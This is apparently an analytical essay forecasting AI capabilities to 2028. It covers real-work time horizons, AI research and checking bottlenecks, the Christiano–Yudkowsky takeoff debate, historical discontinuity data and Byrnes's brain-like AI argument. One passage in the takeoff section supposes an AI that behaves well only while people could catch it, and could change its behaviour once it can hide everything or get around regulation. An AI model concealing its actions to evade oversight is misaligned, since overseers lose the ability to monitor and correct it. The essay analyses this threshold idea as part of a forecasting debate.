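Company data avoids some of these problems because it covers work that employees wanted done. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to calculate time horizons on real work at an 80% success rate. He found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives several hours for the same models.

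Impossible tasks may explain much of this gap. Some of the tasks that employees give an agent probably can't be done, because a file is missing or the employee has misunderstood the problem. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the logistic curve used earlier, with β = 0.6, the 94% horizon is only a tenth as long as the 80% horizon. So the 33-fold gap between benchmark and real work might shrink to about threefold if impossible tasks were excluded. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum, along with the objection that the capability index is a poor basis for the comparison.

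Impossible tasks can't easily explain why the gap grew, though. If their share and the slope of the curve stay the same, they shorten the horizon by the same factor every month and don't change its doubling time. Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. One possible reason is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, even when the work would take a person no longer. Another is that progress on real work is slower. A few months of data from one company is too little to distinguish these explanations, but it is the most direct evidence so far that useful output may be growing more slowly than benchmark performance.

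### Research and judgment

In research, a person often can't tell whether an output is good just by running it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) studied what happens when agents do the research anyway. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written a large collection of research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas, including optimisation, thermodynamics and catalysis.

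Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review all of the output. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean or a similar program has verified some of the proofs. But they don't yet know how much of the rest is correct, or how much of it is new. The experiment therefore supports both sides, because p seems to be far from zero, at least in theoretical fields, but most of the output isn't useful until someone has read it.

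A survey suggests that many scientists face a milder version of the same problem. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, Gusev and Bernal Neira report. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

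Checking therefore uses up part of the saving, though for many scientists probably not most of it. The 46% is also based on the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Useful output can still grow when there is a bottleneck at a later stage. If a laboratory used to test eight of its ten good ideas a year and now tests twelve of thirty, it runs 50% more experiments, though its backlog of untested ideas grows by eighteen a year instead of two. But having an agent write a proposal in ten minutes does not shorten a six-month experiment.

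Choosing among thirty ideas takes judgment, which was the models' weakest area in METR's November tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports the same rating but says that no design was good enough for METR to use, rather than that none was useful.

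These statements are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard and METR needs something better than the minimum before it will adopt a new evaluation. On that reading, the models had improved a lot in a year and scored higher, but the useful output from the test was still zero because they had not yet produced anything METR would keep.

In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar task in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, drawing on a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). Judging an argument is a kind of checking, so this result is also relevant to whether AI can review other AI systems' work.

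Weak judgment can spoil research even when the technical work is good. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information was important. A reviewer who checked only the code might have missed these mistakes.

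Whether imperfect work counts as useful also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose everything an agent writes falls slightly short of an employer's standard. If the employer throws it all away, p is zero, but if an employee can bring each piece up to standard in an hour, the same output is quite valuable. Because the work is so close to the threshold, a modest improvement could raise p from zero to something substantial within one or two generations of models.

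Judgment could plausibly lag behind because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, preferably within minutes. A test suite or a proof checker provides that, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even experts reviewing a paper often can't predict how much it will matter. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

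The evidence on judgment is still thin. METR's update includes few tasks that test it, and most of the update's human completion times are estimates. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. We can therefore say that judgment is behind, but not by how many months, which a forecast for 2028 would need.

### Whether AI can take over the checking

People who expect a lot of useful output by 2028 can reply that AI can do the checking too, and for mathematics they are largely right. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in September 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to find a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17. OpenAI has since said that the same model resolved more than 100 further open problems, and no team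 of human referees could have checked so much work so quickly.

Even there, mathematicians were still going through the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention the mathematician Terence Tao's argument that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them. Proof checkers remove most of the verification work, but explanation and acceptance are still limited by how fast people read.

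Most code and research has no equivalent of Lean, so automated checking there depends on AI reviewers, which help only if they notice errors that the original agent missed. Suppose half of an agent's outputs are good and a person spends an hour checking each one, which comes to two hours per useful output. If an AI reviewer screens the outputs first and accepts all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, 95% of what gets through is good, and the person's time per useful output falls to about 63 minutes. If the reviewer shares most of the agent's blind spots and accepts 60% of the bad outputs, only 63% of what gets through is good, and the time falls only to 96 minutes.

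Current data gives some support to each of these possibilities. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result, and they later found no major errors in the part they checked themselves. But the models METR tested were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI reviewer may therefore be good at finding a wrong calculation but poor at noticing that the calculation wasn't worth doing.

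A different reply is that today's limits won't last until 2028. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a failure is evidence about only one model on one date, whereas later models can generally do at least as much as a model that succeeded. The past year's record mostly supports this. Models got better at designing evaluations, and OpenAI's agents now finish many more of their longer tasks alone than they did in the spring. In its November evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, though only on verifiable tasks.

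Newer models also make people faster, at least when the goal is clear. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. These hours include the time people spent checking and making decisions, so the result measures useful work and not just output. But the experiment was a pilot, METR had chosen a problem whose answer is a single number, and participants didn't have to decide whether a faster script was worth having.

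The most important counterevidence comes from Anthropic, where an AI model already leads a quarter of the research work. If checking and judgment put a hard limit on useful research, they should already be slowing the company down. But Mowshowitz highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress there from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that conclusion, and the rest relies heavily on benchmarks, which favour work that is easy to check. Even so, a doubled pace would be hard to explain if most of the AI's research work were worthless.

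None of these replies would do much to speed up adoption outside AI companies. A better model can write a hospital's new scheduling system, and a proof checker might guarantee that it never double-books an operating theatre, but staff still have to learn the system and managers have to trust it. In an AI laboratory, the researcher who asks for an experiment usually uses the result, often on the same day. By 2028, useful output will therefore probably have grown most in AI research and other work with quick, reliable checks, and much less in work where people disagree about what a good result would be.

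## The case that capabilities rise smoothly

Every forecast that extends a trend to 2028 assumes that progress will stay continuous. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the best-known argument that it will in *Takeoff speeds*, which is about the "takeoff", the whole transition to AI that transforms the world. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

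At 3% growth a year, roughly today's rate, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would therefore be extremely fast, and is slow only compared with the view he was arguing against, in which the economy looks fairly ordinary until one system is suddenly far better than everything before it. Events by 2028 could refute his prediction but can hardly confirm it, since a four-year doubling would have to be well under way by now.

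### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's argument has three premises:

- A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will be able to build it earlier.
- The slightly worse version is almost as useful.
- People will see how valuable the technology is and invest heavily, so someone will build the worse version as soon as it is worth building.

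If all three hold, the system that could transform the world arrives after slightly weaker systems have already transformed much of it. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would have had good reason to spend $5 billion on an AI that could only remake the economy, because they would have collected six months of enormous profits.

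In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano applied the argument for smooth growth to AI that improves itself. He argued that if one system could make itself vastly more capable in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done so first. The process should therefore begin with a system that is only just able to improve itself, and people should have time to watch it speed up.

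Worse versions are almost self-evidently easier to build, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that they are almost as useful. If a system with 90% of the final system's ability is worth 80% as much, value rises smoothly along with ability. If it is worth 1% as much, almost all the value arrives with the last small improvement, however gradual the engineering was. Christiano concedes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to an otherwise good historical record. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't work as a nuclear bomb at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent, thinks AI could easily be another exception.

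The argument that no single developer will leap ahead depends on the investment premise. Christiano expects individual AI projects to make sudden gains all the time, for example when someone fixes a mistake in the training method. He doesn't expect this of the best system in the world, because its developers have already made the easy improvements. He attributes the success of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, to a large laboratory taking over a problem where individual programmers had been leading, and he thinks even that jump was worth only a few years of progress. He says his view would be weaker if spending on research and development rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

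Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The two species have similar brains, yet only humans build power stations, so a small change in design apparently made a huge difference in usefulness. He answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so they never acquired simple changes that would have made them better at science. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak.

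That answer assumes that developers are good at finding simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. In the discussion of *continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post on the same dispute, the central question is whether people will continually pursue every such change. If they overlook one for several years and then add it to a system that is already very capable, its abilities could still jump. Heavy investment makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

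### What growing revenue suggests

Christiano later quantified part of the disagreement. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. People who expect a sudden leap think it will come while AI earns less than that, but they rarely specify how much less. Christiano therefore considers a range from $10 million a year (about what a team of ten might earn) to $10 trillion, and treats each tenfold step as equally likely to contain the leap.

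There are six tenfold steps in that range. Each step that AI revenue passes without a leap uses up a sixth of the probability. If revenue has reached R dollars a year, the sudden view gave a chance of

log₁₀(10¹³ / R) / 6

to getting this far without a leap, while the smooth view gave a chance of about 1. Dividing the second number by the first shows how strongly the evidence favours smooth progress. For a starting point, Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

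| Annual AI revenue reached without a leap | Share of the range used up | Factor in favour of smooth progress | Chance of a sudden leap, starting from one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 25% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| $50 billion | 62% | 2.6 | 16% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 8% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put OpenAI's revenue alone at an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. Other companies could easily bring the total to $100 billion. By this method, the evidence favours smooth progress by a factor of about three.

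The last column probably exaggerates the change, because Christiano must already have accounted for some of AI's growth when he gave his one-in-three estimate. If he had accounted for growth up to $1 billion, only the growth since then is new evidence, and the chance falls moderately, from 33% to about 22% at $50 billion or 20% at $100 billion.

It also depends on the range being right. Someone who thinks that language models will never be the kind of AI whose abilities jump has no reason to spread a prediction over language-model revenue. Someone who always expected ordinary AI to become as big a business as the internet would put most of the probability above $1 trillion, and so has learned almost nothing so far. Christiano replies that such a person should explain why AI revenue can reach $1 trillion without AI transforming the world, but can't reach $10 trillion.

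Christiano accepts that the method can't produce evidence for a sudden leap until the leap happens. If one person expects an event at some random time this year and another expects it on 31 December, every uneventful day before then is slight evidence against the first person's view. The more serious problem is that revenue lags behind ability. Customers need time to adopt a system, and a company may keep its best one to itself, so smooth revenue growth is weaker evidence about the systems than about the market.

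### How often past technologies jumped

The argument from usefulness depends on how new technologies normally develop. The research group AI Impacts tried to find this out from history in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020).

The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each case they chose one or more measures, such as the span of the longest bridge or the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. Because they selected cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, their results give a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

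AI Impacts (2019) measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so AI Impacts would record a discontinuity of 95 years. It did not count a jump that only returned a stalled trend to its earlier path, even if the jump made up a century of lost progress at once.

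The researchers recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and labelled those of a hundred years or more "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure from it surprising.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. There were 88 discontinuities in all, 39 of them large, but many came from sparse or erratic data. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missiles and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. Before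 the project, Grace had thought such events were rarer.

Christiano predicts smooth progress on whatever people are trying hard to improve, and data on past discontinuities gives him some support. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they tracked a product's purpose. The sixteen that tracked a single feature, such as a ship's size, had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two, neither of them large. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

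Nuclear weapons fit this pattern less well, because explosive power per kilogram mattered a lot to the people who built them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics, a mechanism with a threshold, and a sudden, massive investment. An AI breakthrough that combined all three would also violate Christiano's premises.

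Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change of pace. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect fast progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

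The survey covers two AI trends, and neither had a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point a few years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

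This offers little reassurance, because ten years of AI progress is enormous. At its long-run pace, the time horizon would double more than 18 times in that period, growing roughly 400,000-fold. A jump of three years would multiply it by 48, from 12 hours to more than three months of full-time work. That would overturn every forecast for 2028, but AI Impacts would not have recorded it because it falls short of ten years.

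The survey is also hard to turn into a probability. On average, each trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, which suggests a 0.2% chance over two years. But such discontinuities also made up 1.4% of new data points. If ten record-breaking AI models appear in two years, and each has a 1.4% chance of being a discontinuity, the chance of at least one is 13%. The true chance for AI could fall outside this range, since most of the trends moved far more slowly than AI and had far fewer new data points per year.

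In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the reasons to expect a jump in progress around artificial general intelligence. It found none of them convincing but considers the question open. One reason is that a developer can make thousands of copies of a new system at once, but copying only magnifies a jump that has already happened. All software can be copied this way, yet a new audio player doesn't revolutionise music, because it replaces players that are only slightly worse.

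### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI capabilities rise smoothly across a much wider range of work than software. The researchers took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them.

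People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that AI had written them. Each grader saw five answers to the same example and scored them from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would react. A 7 means the answer is usable without edits but only just sufficient, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. After discarding and replacing about 43% of the initial data for quality reasons, the researchers had 60,845 evaluations covering 6,648 tasks.

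They tell waves from tides by how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They fit the same kind of curve as METR, written in a different form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

where p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, T is how long the task takes a person, and β is the slope. On a steep curve, AI almost always succeeds at short tasks and almost always fails at long ones. As models improve, the boundary between the two moves towards longer tasks, and the workers it reaches see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. This is a crashing wave. On a flat curve, success rates for short and long tasks are similar and all rise together, like a tide.

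The slope was −0.27. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data on software and research tasks, they got −1.08. Starting from a 60% success rate, the two slopes imply:

| Task length | Success rate with a slope of −0.27 | Success rate with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and separate estimates for each quarter show no sudden break. Slopes varied between types of job, but even the steepest, −0.39 for personal care and service, was far flatter than METR's. The slope for computing and mathematical jobs was −0.29.

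Mertens and colleagues suspect that their results differ from METR's mainly because the tasks are of a different kind. An attempt to find a subtle bug either works or doesn't, while many answers to an office task can be good enough. Errors in the workers' estimates of how long tasks take probably don't explain all of the difference, because they calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. METR's very short tasks don't explain it either, since leaving them out only changes METR's slope to −0.99.

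Even METR's steeper curve doesn't imply that abilities arrive suddenly. For the success rate on a task of fixed length to rise from 20% to 80% on a slope of −1.08, the time horizon has to grow about 370-fold, which takes two and a half years at one doubling every 3.6 months. "Crashing wave" describes how narrow the band of changing tasks is, and that band can move forward at a steady speed.

The flat slope also makes one of the study's numbers misleading. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's trend. But on such a flat curve, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement in the models lets them complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the failure rate, which is halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

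If that pace continues, by 2030 the best models will produce minimally sufficient work on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. The projection is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for better work. Extending the rise from 60% to 70% in the same way gives about 88% on ninety-minute tasks at the end of 2028. The researchers treat their projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But they tested no model from 2026, so they could not have detected a jump or an acceleration that year.

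The tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. Each one fits in a prompt of about 150 words with all the necessary information, and the answer can't exceed 700 words. The models didn't open files, run programs or ask questions. The computing and mathematical tasks supposedly take people 20 hours on average, but most of those hours probably go into finding information and testing things, which the prompt made unnecessary or impossible. That may partly explain why long tasks looked hardly any harder than short ones.

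The quality bar is low as well. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Graders judged answers by reading them, so an answer with a confidently stated mistake that would only show up in use could still score a 7.

### Sudden changes within a smooth average

A smooth average over thousands of tasks can hide sudden changes in a few of them. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and every week AI goes from never succeeding to always succeeding on five more of them. The average rises by a steady half a percentage point a week, although every task jumps. Suppose also that ten of the tasks make up AI research and all depend on the same missing ability. When a model acquires it, all ten jump at once, but the average rises by only one percentage point.

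The data from Mertens and colleagues can't rule out sharp thresholds on individual tasks, because they show success rising gradually for groups of tasks of similar length, not for each task. If length is a poor guide to difficulty, the curve would rise gradually even if every task had its own sharp threshold. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest that such thresholds are common.

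Christiano would answer that developers work hardest on the tasks that matter most, so those tasks are the least likely to have been one easy improvement away from success. AI Impacts adds that an important new ability normally improves some broader measure on which people had already made progress, such as turning money into profit. A new technology also rarely has to replace people all at once. An agent that can do eight of the ten research tasks is already useful to someone who does the other two, so part of the value arrives before agents can do all ten.

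This answer holds where people and AI can share the work, but not where an ability is no use until it passes a threshold. Planes steadily gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump that AI Impacts puts at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace points out that someone watching the right trends could have predicted a similar jump with missiles. A ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to reach another continent, so steady progress in rockets was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin once their range was long enough.

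AI research could have a threshold like this if a laboratory can't leave its agents unsupervised until they almost never need help. If the odds of success for OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour research tasks keep growing as they did between March and October 2026, the agents will finish 98% of those tasks alone around November 2028. The success rate would rise smoothly, but the amount of research done without people might barely rise until the last few months.

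## The case that capabilities will jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a threshold of this kind to determine how advanced AI arrives. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that a small improvement in a technology can enormously change what it does. According to MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, he thought that nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence, and that the first such system would probably come as a surprise and very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. MIRI says Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology and that developers mainly had to keep scaling it up.

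### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. After n generations, 1,000 neutrons have become

1,000 × kⁿ

If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation, then after 10,000 generations fewer than one is left when k is 0.999, but there are about 22 million when k is 1.001. Yudkowsky points out that the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction could almost do so an hour earlier. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would predict, but only by an hour.

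Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, above which improvements compound and below which the process dies out because each improvement leads to less than one further improvement. Christiano answered that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, long before it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He imagined AI first making the whole field twice as productive, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after three.

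This arithmetic helps Christiano's argument. With k at 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. For neutrons that is very little time, but if an AI needed a week to find and test each improvement, doubling would take 13 years. Crossing the threshold causes a sudden jump only if k quickly rises well above 1 or each cycle is very short.

Other thresholds come from the world around the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well, because people would catch it if it didn't. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could suddenly change its behaviour. Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation blocks most of the economic value of slightly better technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He therefore expected the economy to stay close to its usual path until an AI could get around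 the rules.

Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that not every country would refuse to build them. He also agreed with part of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research and then one day change their minds.

### Ideas that a small group could exploit

Christiano's argument assumes that investors know which ideas are worth funding. Yudkowsky thinks they often don't, and borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for important facts that people could discover but few have. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most spending on transport went elsewhere. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with as much computing power was trying to build anything like it. No one launched a cryptocurrency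 a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Even if trillions of dollars go into AI, the decisive system could be an unusual prototype outside mainstream research. One group might spend a billion dollars on an approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

Christiano draws a different lesson from the Wright brothers. Few people were competing with them because the first aeroplanes were nearly worthless, and by the time planes mattered, a whole industry was improving them. He thinks small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, especially in a field where many people have already looked for ideas. He would be surprised by a research project whose result was worth far more than the project cost. Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2 as an example, the DeepMind program that astonished biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins,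 but Christiano guessed its economic value was fairly small.

The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is a better test because it was a new idea central to the field. Yudkowsky listed it among his examples of key insights. Christiano said it had helped significantly, but that the improvement wasn't a huge jump compared with the gains from making models larger. He had only one good chart in mind, so this is weak evidence. But if he is right, even an idea that changed the field did not produce the kind of leap Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

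### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano had already answered the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected humans for building power stations either. It selected them for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same brain turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. Since few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, some small changes to a mind must add many abilities at once. An AI developer could come across one of these changes.

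The comparison shows that such changes exist, but not that developers will find one suddenly or soon. Yudkowsky allows that AI may develop differently, because language models learned shallow patterns across many subjects before they learned to think deeply about any. Human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so the two differ in more than design. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before they began farming, but an AI wouldn't have to wait that long because it would start with what people have since written.

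In a later round of the discussion, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that if about one technology in twenty has a sudden, outsized impact, forecasters should give AI about a 5% chance of having one unless something sets it apart. Nuclear weapons relied on new physics, which would have justified a higher estimate, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the history of steam engines and telescopes was nearly irrelevant. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so forecasters should study how minds work instead of how often inventions cause upheaval.

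Their disagreement depends on whether human-level AI will be a larger version of current systems or something different in kind.

### Finding a smooth curve afterwards

Yudkowsky also complains that predictions of smooth progress are too easy to satisfy. After any leap, someone can find an earlier system with most of the same parts. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods, so its technical history looks gradual, but in his view it broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

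Christiano replied that he has no strong view about how many parts the earlier system will share, but he predicts that it will be able to do practically the same things. For Go, he would measure the rating points programs gained per year or per unit of research spending. He expected AlphaGo's results to fit a reasonable curve once the chart accounted for DeepMind's much larger budget. This is a real prediction, but nobody had drawn the curve beforehand, which illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint.

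Christiano countered that Yudkowsky predicts extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual before then. Yudkowsky agreed that both of them would expect current trends to continue in a straight line in the near term. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. They struggled to find bets they could make, partly because some of Yudkowsky's predictions would come true only as the world ended. They later agreed on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

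### A missing learning method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a more specific version of the argument. He expects a more brain-like learning method, which nobody has found yet, to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks language models will never reach that level, and he does not expect their abilities to jump.

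Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units and, he believes, uses roughly the same learning method throughout. The genome is fairly small, so the design can't be very complicated. Yet people with this one design have invented farming, computers and rockets. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within hours, with no change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it.

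His estimates for what happens once someone finds it are extreme:

- **Computing power:** About one consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed.
- **Work:** Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario has AI systems and people doing millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap.
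- **Time:** The system would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years, and possibly within a single training run.

Developers would have little warning because most of the work comes before the method looks useful. Language models learn by imitating human text, so they acquire many abilities early. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from almost nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. For a long time it would be worse than language models at nearly everything and would attract little money. Once it caught up with people, more training, speed and simulated neurons would soon take it past them. Its developers would also have little need to sell it, because it would be cheap to train. Christiano's evidence from AI revenue is therefore hardly relevant to this scenario.

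Christiano could object that speed, size and copying would help weaker versions too, which would spread the progress out. Byrnes answers that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. This is the weakest step in his argument, because engineers often discover bottlenecks only when they run into them. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made a related objection, that even a simple core of intelligence could take a long time to turn into working algorithms.

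Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no reason to expect the new method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's core algorithm. A reply pointed out that researchers have only recently been able to afford the necessary computing power. Byrnes himself guesses that the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, which means 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025. So even he doesn't expect this jump to affect what AI can do in 2028.

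### Why progress in language models is weak evidence

Byrnes expects another method to overtake language models. Whether or not he is right, language models will keep improving for now, so a smooth rise in the time horizon is little evidence either way.

Trends in language models also can't show how much computing power another method would need. Even two existing designs, the transformer and an older one called the LSTM, improve along different curves as they get larger. In a passage added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models have had a long run of efficiency gains because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power. He expects no similarly long run for a brain-like system, which he says would not share that dependence.

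But Byrnes also makes claims about what language models can't do, which progress can refute. He thinks they will never found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also expects them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, and never become autonomous researchers. The events of 2026 count against this second prediction. Claude now leads part of Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents finish some research tasks of several hours without help. People still supervise the work and choose its direction, though, so the ability that Byrnes considers essential could be missing.

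One of his analogies is also out of date. He compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize, perhaps only because nobody had hit on the right idea. A proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026. If today's AI can find ideas that eluded mathematicians for more than a century and a half, it might also find a better learning method. Byrnes considers this unlikely, but says he would still be worried about what came next.

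### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 estimates showed the time horizon growing faster without any very large jump, replied to Byrnes with separate probabilities for different events:

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | About 3% |
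| A sudden advance in methods causes a jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| The same kind of jump happens at any point before AI is far beyond human level | About 20% |

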